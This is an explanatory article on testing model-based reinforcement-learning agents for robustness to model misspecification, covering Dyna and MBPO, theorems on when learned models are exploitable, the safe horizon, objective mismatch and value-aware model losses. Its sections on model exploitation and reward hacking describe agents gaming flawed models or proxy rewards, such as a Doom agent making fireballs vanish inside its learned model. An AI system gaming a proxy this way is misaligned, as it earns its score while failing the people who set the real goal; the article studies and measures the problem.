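# Testing reinforcement-learning agents for robustness to model misspecification and model exploitation

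## What is tested when an agent learns from a model of its environment?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a high total reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns an approximate model of how its surroundings respond to its actions. It can then practise inside the model, so it needs fewer trials in the real system. The model is always partly wrong. Because training favours whatever behaviour scores best, it can settle on behaviour that scores well only because of the model's mistakes, a failure that researchers call model exploitation. To test for it, they make the model worse or its task harder, then measure how well the agent performs in the real system and how far off its own estimates of that performance were.

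### A pendulum as the working example

Gymnasium's *Pendulum*, a task from a public library of test problems, is small enough to show all the parts. A rod hangs from a fixed pivot, and the agent has to swing it upright and keep it there. At every step the agent observes the *state*: the two coordinates of the rod's free end and its angular velocity. It chooses an *action*, a torque between −2 and 2 newton-metres, and receives the next state together with a *reward*, a single number:

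r = −(θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001τ²)

Here θ is the angle from upright, ω is the angular velocity and τ is the torque. The best possible reward is 0, which the agent gets when the rod is upright and still and no torque is applied. The worst is about −16.3. An episode lasts 200 steps.

The *environment* is the true process in which the agent acts. In this case it is a simulator, which can cause confusion because engineers often call a simulator a model. *Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Voelcker, Liao and colleagues, 2022) uses "model" only for the learned approximation and "environment" for the true dynamics it approximates, which is clearer.

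A *policy* is the rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *return* of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), the *effective horizon*, which is roughly the number of steps that matter. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps. A rod that hangs motionless gets a reward of about −9.87 per step, so its return over an endless episode would be about −987, compared with 0 for a rod already balanced.

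The agent cannot wait for the end of every trajectory to find out whether an action was good. It relies on a *value function*, which Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, define for a state and an action as the expected return from taking that action and following the policy afterwards. This function satisfies a recursive relation, the Bellman equation:

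Q(s, a) = E[ r + γQ(s′, a′) ]

The next state is s′, and a′ is the action that the policy takes there. The agent doesn't know the true Q, so it trains a network, the *critic*, to estimate it. The training target is the reward plus γ times the critic's own estimate at the next state, and the policy shifts towards actions to which the critic assigns high values. The critic's estimate therefore depends on another estimate, and both depend on the next state being correct. If a model supplies that state with an error ε, the target becomes r + γV(s′ + ε), where V is the value of a state. Voelcker and colleagues conclude that the damage depends on both the size of the error and how sharply the value function changes around that state, so a large error in a direction that does not affect value does no harm.

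### The Dyna loop

Richard Sutton introduced Dyna in 1990 as an architecture that combines learning, planning and acting. The name has since widened. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, it covers any use of a learned model to generate synthetic data for an otherwise model-free learner, meaning one that needs transitions but no model. The loop runs as follows:

1. The agent acts in the environment with its current policy and stores every transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer.
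2. It fits a model to the buffer, usually by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the recorded next states most probable. With a handful of discrete states this is mere counting: the estimated probability of s′ is the fraction of times s′ followed that state and action. The pendulum's continuous states call for a function approximator such as a neural network.
3. From some starting state, the policy picks an action and the model supplies a next state and reward. Repeating this k times gives a simulated rollout of length k.
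4. The agent updates its critic and policy on the simulated transitions.
5. It goes back to the environment with the new policy and begins again.

An agent can use real experience both to improve its model and to improve its value function and policy directly, according to McGill University's course slides *Model-Based RL* (2026). *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, by Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020), characterises Dyna by its updates, which do not distinguish between real and simulated transitions, so a false transition carries the same weight as a true one.

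The return to the environment in step 5 matters because a changed policy visits states that the old data barely covers. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) measures the effect in a battle-arena video game with ten heroes, in which teams destroy each other's towers. On its own training data, the initial model predicted tower falls at the right rate, with 71% precision. On real games played by the final policy, the same model predicted 1.79 times as many falls as occurred, and its precision dropped to 29%. Accuracy on the original training data would not have revealed this problem. Continued training on the policy's newest games lowered the ratio to 1.16 and raised precision to 52%, so the loop did repair the model in the states the policy visits, though only partly in this case.

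### How MBPO fills in the loop

Many later tests alter a part of Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), a version of Dyna. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) built MBPO's model as an ensemble of seven neural networks. Each network outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state and reward, whose variance can represent noise. Each also trains on its own resampling of the data, so the networks tend to disagree where data is scarce. At every simulated step, the algorithm picks one of the seven at random. The critic and policy come from soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard model-free method.

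MBPO runs the current policy in the model for k steps, starting from a real state drawn from the replay buffer, rather than simulating a whole task from its beginning. Even for a task of 1,000 steps, a rollout can be a single step long. The buffer therefore both determines where the model is accurate and supplies the states from which rollouts start. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) separates these two functions.

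In *When to Trust Your Model*, each network has four hidden layers of 200 units, or 400 for the simulated human figure called Humanoid. For every real step, the agent generates 400 rollouts and makes 20 to 40 policy updates. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot used in much of the later testing, the rollout length grows from 1 to 15 steps during training. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, synthetic transitions often outnumber real ones in the updates by a factor of roughly 5 to 20 once the model is good enough. The critic therefore often learns mainly from transitions that include any errors the model makes.

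The case for short rollouts is partly mathematical. Janner and colleagues proved that a policy's return in the environment is at least its return in the model minus a penalty, which grows with the model's error and with the change in policy since the data was collected. For full-length rollouts, the main term of the penalty includes the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ = 0.99. The bound is very pessimistic. Even the version for branched rollouts guarantees the highest return at a rollout length of zero, which means not using the model at all. Janner and colleagues used a model anyway because they found that, with more training data, its error rose more slowly as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. On Hopper, single-step rollouts kept much of MBPO's advantage, while 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning.

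MBPO needed far fewer real steps than SAC on the original benchmark. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it took 300,000 steps to reach the performance that SAC reached in 3 million. However, *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) ran MBPO with the same settings on fifteen tasks from another collection, the DeepMind Control Suite, and singled out six on which training did not improve the policy at all. The paper attributes these failures to the updates on simulated data, because MBPO without those updates is the same as SAC. A robustness result for MBPO on Hopper is therefore weak evidence about other environments, even closely related ones.

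### Three sources of prediction error

A model can mispredict for different reasons, which need different remedies. Abbas and colleagues distinguish randomness in the environment (*aleatoric uncertainty*), uncertainty about the model's parameters due to limited data (*parameter uncertainty*), and a model class that cannot represent the environment's dynamics (*model inadequacy*).

| Source of error | Example with the pendulum | Would more data remove it? | Would more capacity remove it? |
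|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Unpredictable gusts push the rod | No | No |
| Too little data | The buffer holds few steps near upright | Yes, in the limit | No |
| Inadequate model class | The model is a linear function | No | Yes, if the larger class contains the dynamics |

*Capacity* is the range of functions a model can represent. Experimenters usually vary it by changing the number of layers and units. The linear case shows why more data cannot make up for too little capacity. Over a short step, each coordinate of the rod's free end changes by an amount roughly proportional to the angular velocity times the other coordinate. No linear function of the three readings can represent this product, so the best linear fit stays wrong however many swings the agent records.

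In practice the categories overlap. Abbas and colleagues point out that x + sin(x) can be described equally well as a complicated function or as a straight line with disturbances, so a model that is too small can fit perfectly regular behaviour as noise. A model's limits can also add to the error when the environment really is random. Moerland and colleagues explain that a deterministic network trained on squared error learns the average of the possible next states. When those states fall into separate clusters, the average may be a state the environment never produces, and part of the error arises because the model cannot represent the randomness.

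Missing information can also make deterministic dynamics look random. If an experimenter hides the pendulum's velocity, for example, two identical readings can precede different movements. A network can partly recover the velocity if it also receives earlier readings, but making it bigger without them doesn't help. Moerland and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, partial observability, and an experiment that removes state features has to account for it.

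Ensembles such as MBPO's address the first two rows of the table much better than the last. If every network in the ensemble is too small, then with enough data they can converge on similar wrong answers, and their agreement wrongly suggests that their error is low. Abbas and colleagues saw this on a simple curve-fitting problem with 5,000 training points, where the spread of the small networks' predictions did not reflect their errors even inside the training range.

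### Two senses of misspecification

*Model misspecification* here mainly means that no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the environment (the last row of the table). It can cause harm even if the environment never changes. For example, the linear pendulum model is wrong from the start of training onward.

Researchers also use "misspecification" for training a policy under one set of dynamics and testing it under another, though *dynamics shift* is a better name for this. For example, an experimenter can train an agent with the pendulum's gravity at its default of 10 metres per second squared and test it at 12. An agent whose model was perfect at 10 may fail at 12, and so may an agent that never had a model. Data from the new setting would help a model adapt only if it has the capacity to represent the new dynamics. The dynamics can also change while the agent is still learning,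 and Moerland and colleagues warn that performance may then deteriorate fast if the agent keeps relying on its old model.

The two conditions can occur together, but a test of one is a poor test of the other. For example, Gymnasium's *Inverted Pendulum*, a pole on a moving cart, runs on a physics simulator that allows experiments with different gravity. A policy that still balances the pole when gravity changes can tolerate that shift, but the test doesn't establish whether the agent's model could represent the original dynamics.

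### The general form of the tests

An experimenter changes one factor, holds the others fixed and compares the results. In one experiment, Voelcker and colleagues kept the structure of MBPO on Hopper and varied only the size of the networks. In another, they added state features that had their own dynamics but were irrelevant to the task. They repeated the runs 16 times. Abbas and colleagues tested a different Dyna-style agent using models with 128, 64, 16 or 4 hidden units, and ran each configuration 30 times. They kept the settings that had worked best for the model-free version of the agent and retuned only the model's learning rate for each size. Retuning it was sensible because a learning rate chosen for a large network may work poorly for a small one, and the experiment would then measure the effect of bad tuning.

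It is hard to vary the model while holding everything else fixed, because the model affects its own later training data. A smaller model, for example, leads to a different policy, which collects different data for training the next model. One safeguard is a *true-dynamics control*, a run that replaces the learned model with the environment's own dynamics and keeps everything else the same. If the agent still fails, the model's errors cannot fully explain the failure.

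A test of an agent that learns from a model should record both the policy's return in the environment, which measures how well the policy performs, and the critic's *value-estimation bias*. This bias is the average of the critic's estimate minus the return that the same policy obtains, and it shows whether the critic overestimates or underestimates returns. A low return has many possible causes, such as poor exploration, but a positive bias alongside it makes errors in the critic's values a more likely cause. Bias alone can also mislead, because a critic that overestimates every action by the same amount still ranks the actions correctly.

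*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the second measurement, the percentage error of the value estimates, over ten random seeds, alongside performance and the model's prediction error. Its experiments extended an existing algorithm, MR.Q, by using the model to search for good action sequences. The agent overestimated values in nearly every environment, and performance improved only on Ant, where overestimation was lowest. The model's prediction error did not correlate with the performance of the search, so measuring that error alone would have done little to explain the failures.

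In a related test, Janner and colleagues compared a policy's return inside the model with its return in the environment. For a trained Hopper policy the two were highly correlated, and across their environments the model tended to underestimate the real return. This is evidence against exploitation in MBPO as they ran it, with short rollouts and full-sized networks. They did not repeat the comparison with smaller networks.

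## When does a model error become exploitation?

A delivery robot plans its routes with a learned model of an office building. The model puts one wall a metre away from its true position, which leaves a gap where the building has none. While the robot works on other floors, this mistake doesn't affect its routes. When a delivery takes the robot past that wall, the route through the gap scores higher in the model than the longer route around it, and the robot runs into the wall. The prediction error is the same in both cases, but it matters only in the second, where it changes which route scores highest.

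### From cart-poles to *Doom*

Researchers described this failure before it had a settled name. In *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (1996), Schneider tried to move a simulated cart quickly to a target without dropping the pole balanced on it. Schneider fitted a nonlinear model to 50 data points from a cautious linear controller and computed the policy that would be best if the model were correct. This policy worked from 12 units away but crashed from further out, because the best path in the model went far beyond the pole angles and speeds in the data. A planner that allowed for the model's uncertainty succeeded from 17 units with the same 50 points. "Exploiting" in the title refers to the designer's use of uncertainty estimates, which is almost the opposite of the current meaning.

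In the best-known case, Ha and Schmidhuber (*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, 2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a scene from the video game *Doom*, where monsters shoot fireballs from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. In some runs inside the model, the agent moved so that the monsters never fired, and fireballs that had begun to form went out. The agent could read the model's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

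A temperature setting controlled how random the model's predictions were. At a temperature of 0.10, the trained agent survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the model but 193 in the real game, where random play lasted 210. At 1.15, the model was harder than the game, and the agent averaged 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game. At 1.30, however, its average in the real game fell to 753 steps.

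A year later, Janner and colleagues used "model exploitation" to refer to the resulting gap between predicted and true returns. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), these two papers established the phrase.

### A definition based on order

A gap between predicted and true returns does not have to mislead the agent. As with a critic that overestimates every action equally, an equal error for every policy leaves their order intact. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines exploitation by the order of the policies. Let J_E(π) be the expected return of policy π in the environment and J_M(π) its expected return in the model. The model is *exploitable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

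J_E(π) > J_E(π′) and J_M(π′) > J_M(π)

The definition depends on the task, including its reward function and discount factor, and on the set of permitted policies. It requires only that such a pair of policies exists. Exploitation itself happens when an agent optimising in the model moves from π to π′.

A two-state example from the same paper shows how small the error can be. Imagine a machine that earns a reward of 1 per step while it runs and nothing after it breaks, which is permanent. It has two settings. In the environment, setting A is safe and setting B breaks the machine with probability 0.01 at each step. The model has the two settings the wrong way round. With an effective horizon of 11 steps (γ = 10/11), the returns are:

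| Policy | Return in the environment | Return in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Always use A | 11 | 10 |
| Always use B | 10 | 11 |

The risky setting earns 10 because the 99% chance of surviving each step further discounts future rewards, giving 1/(1 − 0.99γ) = 10. Every probability in the model is within 0.01 of its true value, yet an agent that relies on the model chooses the wrong setting.

The *Doom* scores do not meet this definition by themselves. Each agent was scored in a model set to a different temperature, so the published figures never compare two policies in the same model. *World Models* (2018), a longer account of the work, also reports that at a temperature of 0.10 the monsters failed to fire whatever the agent did. Almost every policy gets the maximum score in such a model. An agent trained there does badly in the game because it had nothing to learn from, which is different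 from learning to prefer a bad policy to a good one. The trick of extinguishing fireballs is a better candidate for exploitation. To confirm it, an experimenter would run that policy and a competent one in the same model and then in the game.

### Why some reversal almost always exists

The main theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is that if the set of policies contains an open subset, every model is exploitable unless the model or the environment is trivial, or the two are equivalent.

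*Trivial* means that all policies in the set have the same return, so there is no order to reverse. This is nearly the case in the *Doom* model at low temperature. *Equivalent* means that the policies have the same order by return in the model as in the environment. An equivalent model can still be wrong about nearly every transition. In one three-state example from the paper, the model is the true dynamics mixed with 30% uniform noise, and the policies differ in a single probability. The noise changes all the returns without changing their order.

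In a problem with finitely many states and actions, a policy is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state. The *open subset* condition requires a set of policies to include some policy together with every other policy whose probabilities are close enough to its own. The set of all policies meets this condition, but a list of ten saved policies does not. The policies that a small network can represent may not meet it either, if the network cannot adjust the probabilities in each state independently.

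The proof uses the gradient of each return, which is the direction in which small changes to the policy raise that return fastest. Suppose that, at some policy, the environment's return rises at a rate of 1 with a probability p and does not depend on another probability q, while the model's return rises at a rate of 1 with both. Raising p by 0.001 and lowering q by 0.002 then raises the environment's return by 0.001 and lowers the model's by 0.001, so the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. The same construction works wherever the two gradients point in different directions.

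There is no reversal only if the gradients of the two returns point the same way throughout the open subset. In a finite problem, each return solves a system of linear equations, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. If the gradients of two such functions align throughout even a tiny region, they align everywhere. The two returns then rise and fall together across all policies, so the model is equivalent to the environment. A model that is neither trivial nor equivalent must therefore have a reversed pair somewhere in the open subset.

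The theorem also holds for the set of policies whose return is within any fixed margin of the best, and for the set of policies that are almost deterministic. However, an experimenter compares a finite number of policies, and the theorem does not guarantee a reversal among them. The paper gives an example with three policies, where one earns the reward at every step, one never earns it, and one falls in between. Every possible dynamics model ranks these three correctly. If a test finds no reversal among a few saved policies, the result may therefore reflect the choice of policies more than the model.

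### Comparison with reward hacking

The definition adapts an earlier one for reward hacking, in which an agent does well on a *proxy*, a flawed substitute for the true reward, but badly on the true reward itself. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In the paper's example, a person wants a robot to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point, but rewards it only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic then earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms (1 point versus 0), but less true reward (1 point versus 2).

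In reward hacking, the reward function is wrong and the dynamics stay fixed, while in model exploitation the dynamics are wrong and the reward function stays fixed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that every case of exploitation can be rewritten as a case of hacking. The proof uses *visit counts*, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying each visit count by the matching reward and adding up the results gives the policy's return.

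In a reversed pair, π is better in the environment and π′ is better in the model. A new reward can make π′ better in the environment without changing the environment's dynamics. For each state and action, this reward equals the visit count under π′ minus the visit count under π. With it, π′ beats π by the sum of the squared differences between their visit counts, which is always positive. The original reward ranks π higher, so the two reward functions are hackable.

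The reverse does not hold. Suppose one reward function gives 1 whenever the agent presses a left button, and another gives 1 whenever it presses a right button. The two functions rank the policies "always left" and "always right" in opposite orders, so they are hackable. But no error in the dynamics can reverse the order of these policies under the first reward function, because "always left" receives 1 at every step, whichever states the presses lead to.

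This asymmetry matters for agents such as MBPO, whose model predicts rewards as well as next states. A reversal can come from either prediction. An experimenter can separate the two sources by supplying the true reward function, so that the model predicts only next states.

Skalse and colleagues also caution that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, because an optimiser may never find the policies concerned. The same is true of exploitability. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) looks at the outcome of optimisation instead. Under its definition, as restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

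*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* suggests correlation as one way to get a more graded measure for models. Comparing the agent with a reference policy is also a useful check. In the *Doom* experiment, random play supplied the model's training data and survived for 210 steps, compared with 193 for the agent trained at a temperature of 0.10. The agent was meant to improve on random play but did no better, though the scores vary too much to show that it did worse.

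### The size of the reversal and the safe horizon

Because the theorem shows that some reversal is almost certain, a test that returns only "exploitable" or "not exploitable" gives little information about a model. The reversal in the gradient example was 0.001, too small to notice. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore introduces *ε-exploitation*. A model is ε-exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that π beats π′ by more than ε in the environment and π′ beats π by more than ε in the model.

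Large reversals are avoidable if the agent does not look too far ahead. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions, and let every reward lie between 0 and 1. There is then no ε-exploitation on any set of policies as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than the *safe horizon*:

H = ½ [ 1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ]

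For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the square root is √400 = 20, so H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11 and the discount factor can be at most 1 − 1/11, or about 0.909. A simpler rule is to keep the effective horizon below √(ε/δ), which is 10 here, so the discount factor must be below 0.9. The exact formula cannot be improved, because the reversal for the machine with two settings is exactly 1 at a horizon of 11 and exceeds 1 at any longer horizon.

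At the more usual γ = 0.99, the same tolerance would require δ to be about 0.0001. Lowering γ allows a larger δ, but the agent then gives little weight to rewards that arrive after the first dozen or so steps.

The formula rests on the *simulation lemma*, a standard limit on how far a policy's return in a model can differ from its return in the environment. With exact rewards and an effective horizon h, the original limit is δh(h − 1). *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that this is often far too high. For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.999, the original limit allows an error of 9,990 in a return that cannot exceed 1,000.

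The original proof adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, so that after 200 steps it has misplaced 200%. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of probability on which the model and the environment still agree, which is at least 0.99ᵗ after t steps. Their limit is

B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

This gives 909 in the same example, and no smaller limit is valid in general. If the model reverses a pair of policies by more than ε on both sides, its errors on the two policies total more than 2ε, so at least one error exceeds ε. That is impossible if B is no greater than ε, so setting B = ε and solving for h gives the formula for the safe horizon.

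Because both margins must exceed ε, the definition excludes any pair in which the model ranks the worse policy higher by ε or less, however much the agent loses in the environment by choosing it. Within the safe horizon, the same argument limits this loss, because the two margins together cannot exceed 2ε. In the worked example, the best policy in the model could therefore earn up to 2 less in the environment than the best policy there, which is twice the stated tolerance. An experimenter should record this loss separately. For reward hacking, Skalse and colleagues similarly suggest a threshold based on the true reward alone.

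The safe horizon is also a poor predictor of the reversal in a particular model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares four models of a three-state problem with γ = 0.9, in which no return can exceed 10:

| Model | Worst-case error δ | Largest reversal | Largest reversal the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| Trivial | 0.40 | 0 | 7.83 |
| Exploitable | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |
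| Exploitable | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |

Of the two exploitable models, the one with the smaller worst-case error has a reversal more than six times as large. Four small examples cannot establish a general pattern, but they show that δ cannot replace running the policies in both the model and the environment and measuring the reversal.

### Worst-case error and average error

These theorems cover only problems with finitely many states and actions, which leaves out the pendulum and most simulated robots. The pendulum's true next state is a single point. If a model predicts a point a millionth of a degree away, the true and predicted distributions don't overlap, so δ = 1. The formula then gives a safe horizon of 1 + ε, as if the model were useless. Extending the safe horizon to continuous states would require a different error measure, based on how far the predicted state is from the true one.

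The other limitation is that δ is a worst case. Suppose the delivery robot's model is completely wrong about a cellar whose door opens one time in a million. Then δ is again 1, and with ε = 1 the safe horizon is 2 steps, although the error would almost never affect a delivery.

Li and Yang (2023), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of misspecification. It is *globally bounded* if the error is small for every state and action. It is *locally bounded* if, for every policy, the error is small on average over the states and actions that the policy reaches. They measure a model's error by the error in the predicted value of the next state, so a wrong prediction that leaves the value unchanged does not count. The cellar example violates the global bound but can satisfy the local one.

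Li and Yang prove that an agent can learn well under the weaker, local condition. Over K episodes, its total shortfall from the best policy grows roughly in proportion to √K + Kζ, where ζ is the local bound on the error. As K grows, the √K term becomes negligible per episode, but the Kζ term leaves a loss per episode, proportional to ζ, that more data does not remove. The proof applies to an algorithm that widens its set of plausible models to allow for misspecification, then acts on the most optimistic of them. It does not cover MBPO or other agents that plan with only their best-fitting model.

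Requiring the average error to be small for *every* policy is demanding, and the corridor model with the misplaced wall does not meet that requirement. Its error is close to zero when averaged over the robot's old routes, but a policy that uses the supposed gap encounters the error on every trip. Schneider's cart had the same problem because the model had data only from cautious movements, and the policy computed from it went to states those movements had not covered.

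## Why does lower prediction error not guarantee a better agent?

A model learns to predict next states, but the agent uses it to choose actions. Lower prediction error helps the agent only if the errors that shrink affect its choices. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem *objective mismatch* and measured it on two simulated tasks.

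### Likelihood and reward

Lambert and colleagues ran their experiments with PETS, an algorithm that replans at every step by simulating many action sequences in the learned model and carrying out the first action of the best one. They collected 1,000 models of cart-pole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, and 2,400 models of half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They compared each model's log-likelihood, which maximum-likelihood training raises, with the average reward PETS earned using that model over ten trials. On data from expert runs, higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward. On data covering the full range of states, there was no clear trend.

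They also trained cart-pole models on the wide-ranging data and tested the controller after each training pass. With the probabilistic networks, reward peaked and then fell, while the likelihood on held-out data was still slowly improving after 500 passes. Choosing the model with the best likelihood would therefore not have given the best controller.

In a third experiment, they started with a cart-pole model whose controller earned a reward of 176. They searched for changes to the model's last layer, which holds about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood of the validation data. The reward dropped to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. The search shows that such models exist, but ordinary training may rarely produce them. The validation data also came from earlier runs, so the altered model may have been much less accurate in the states its own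 controller reached.

Later work also found that better prediction did not always improve performance. On *LunarLander*, a simulated landing task, *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports that prediction error kept falling during training, even over several steps, while the return of a planner using the same models could rise and then collapse. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) studies language-model agents that learn to predict the next observation in text-based tasks. Training on mismatched observations lowered their prediction accuracy by 15.3–61.6%, but the share of tasks solved at the first attempt differed by less than 3 percentage points. In *DRILL* (2026), world models trained to improve robot policies led to more successful policies across five simulators, despite larger errors in the predicted pixels.

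Some errors are too rare to noticeably raise average prediction error. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) examines game models that a language model writes as code. A program with one wrong rule can pass an accuracy check because the rule seldom applies, but an agent that plans with that program can still lose.

### An example with two features

Suppose a cart has to reach a charger. Its state consists of its distance from the charger and the brightness of a ceiling lamp. The value of a state is −10 times the distance, and brightness does not affect it. The true next state has a distance of 2 and a brightness of 5, so its value is −20.

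| Model | Predicted distance | Predicted brightness | Squared error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 9 | 0 |

Model A has one-ninth of model B's squared error, but only A gives the critic a wrong training target, which is off by 9 when γ = 0.9.

A model with enough capacity could predict both features. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives an example in which maximum likelihood selects the worse model because capacity is limited. An agent chooses between two candidates, which succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3. Each trial also has ten yes-or-no outcomes that don't affect success, each with a probability of "yes" of 0.1 for the first candidate and 0.9 for the second. The model has one parameter per candidate, which serves as the probability of success and of each "yes".

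The maximum-likelihood value is the average of the eleven probabilities. For the better candidate this is (0.8 + 10 × 0.1)/11, or about 0.16, and for the worse one (0.3 + 10 × 0.9)/11, or about 0.85. An agent that relies on the model therefore always picks the worse candidate. If the same one-parameter model were fitted only to success, the agent would pick the better one.

### Value equivalence

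*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reviews 46 papers that propose remedies. Some remedies change how both the model and the policy learn. For example, *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) trains the model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the return in the environment. The policy then learns to avoid states where the model's predictions are unrealistic. The most common approach is to look for a model that gives the right values, even if it predicts some states wrongly.

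*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) makes this precise by calling a model *value equivalent* to the environment, for given sets of policies and value functions, if it produces the same Bellman update as the environment for every policy and function in those sets. For the cart's value function, model B meets this condition on the transition in the table, but model A does not. The exploitability theorem used a different equivalence, which concerned only the order of the policies' returns.

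Requiring a model to match only a few value functions leaves much of the model unconstrained. With 100 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities have 39,600 free parameters. According to a formula from Grimm and colleagues, equivalence for all policies and ten value functions can still leave up to 36,000 of them free. This freedom allows a small model to leave out the lamp. Grimm and colleagues also prove that maximum likelihood can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when the model class contains one.

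This freedom is risky because a model that is equivalent for the current critic may stop being equivalent when the critic changes. As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models remain equivalent, until only the true dynamics are left.

### From value error to a weighted squared error

When the model's prediction ŝ replaces the true next state s′ and the reward is correct, the critic's target changes by γ times the difference in expected value. Squaring this difference, dropping the constant γ and averaging over the recorded transitions gives the *value-aware loss*:

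L = average of (E[V(ŝ)] − V(s′))²

The first version, from 2017, minimized the worst-case error over a set of value functions. That error is hard to compute for neural networks, so a 2018 version called IterVAML uses the critic's current estimate instead.

This loss depends on the critic's value at ŝ, which may be a state that the agent has never visited. *VaGraM*, the loss that Voelcker and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoids this by using a first-order Taylor expansion, a straight-line approximation of the value function around the recorded state s′:

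V(ŝ) ≈ V(s′) + g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + gₙeₙ

Here eᵢ is the prediction error in feature i, and gᵢ is the rate at which the value changes with that feature at s′. For a deterministic model, substituting the expansion into the loss cancels V(s′) and leaves (g₁e₁ + … + gₙeₙ)² for each transition. The loss now requires information from the critic only about recorded states.

The new loss can be zero for wrong predictions, however, because errors in different features can cancel. Suppose the pendulum's value falls by 3 per radian of angle and by 1 per unit of angular velocity. If the model predicts an angle 1 radian too large and a velocity 3 units too low, the loss is (−3 + 3)² = 0. It is also zero for errors of 100 and −300. The zero-loss predictions form a line through the true state, or a hyperplane when there are more features. Far from the true state, the straight-line approximation no longer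 describes the value function, so the actual error in value can be large.

To remove these solutions, Voelcker and colleagues replace the loss with an upper bound. The square of a sum of n numbers is at most n times the sum of their squares, so

(g₁e₁ + … + gₙeₙ)² ≤ n(g₁²e₁² + … + gₙ²eₙ²)

Without the constant n, the right-hand side is the VaGraM loss, a squared error that weights each feature by gᵢ² at each recorded transition. The pendulum errors of 1 and −3 now give a loss of 9 + 9 = 18. In the cart example, the weights are 100 for distance and 0 for brightness, so model A has a loss of 100 and model B a loss of 0. The drawback of the bound is that it also penalises small errors that really do cancel.

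The weights are reliable only if the critic is accurate. If the critic wrongly treats a feature as irrelevant, the model learns to neglect that feature, and the critic then trains on the model's predictions. Voelcker and colleagues therefore started the critic on real transitions only and raised the share of simulated transitions to 95% over the first 40,000 steps.

### The pendulum experiment

Voelcker and colleagues compared squared error, the value-aware loss and VaGraM on the pendulum. To stop the model from influencing the critic, they first ran SAC without a model and saved its value function every 200 steps. They then trained linear models and neural networks with a single hidden layer of 16 units on states spread evenly over the state space, with the true next states as targets. After every 1,000 training steps, they moved to the next saved value function. They scored each model by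 its value-aware loss on held-out data.

The linear models remained stable under all three losses. The value-aware loss gave the lowest error, followed by VaGraM and then squared error. With the neural network, the value-aware loss worked for the first value function but diverged rapidly once that function changed. The model was predicting states that a pendulum cannot reach. SAC had never trained the value function on such states, so its values there were arbitrary, and minimizing the loss had moved the predictions to points where those values happened to match the correct ones. They no longer matched after the next update to the value function. A test that used only the first value function would not have revealed this failure.

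VaGraM and squared error reached roughly the same solution with the neural network, which was large enough to approximate the dynamics well.

*λ-AC* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2023) later attributed earlier failures of the value-aware loss largely to the design of the models. Its models predicted a learned representation of the state, and an additional loss trained them to match the representation of the real next state. With both changes, the value-aware loss was stable on Walker-run, a simulated running task, but it still diverged without the additional loss.

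### When value-aware training should help

The theory predicts that value-aware training has an advantage when the model is too small to represent the dynamics or when the state contains features irrelevant to the task. The model then has to make some errors, and the loss determines which ones. A model with ample capacity and data can make all its errors small, so how the loss weights them matters much less.

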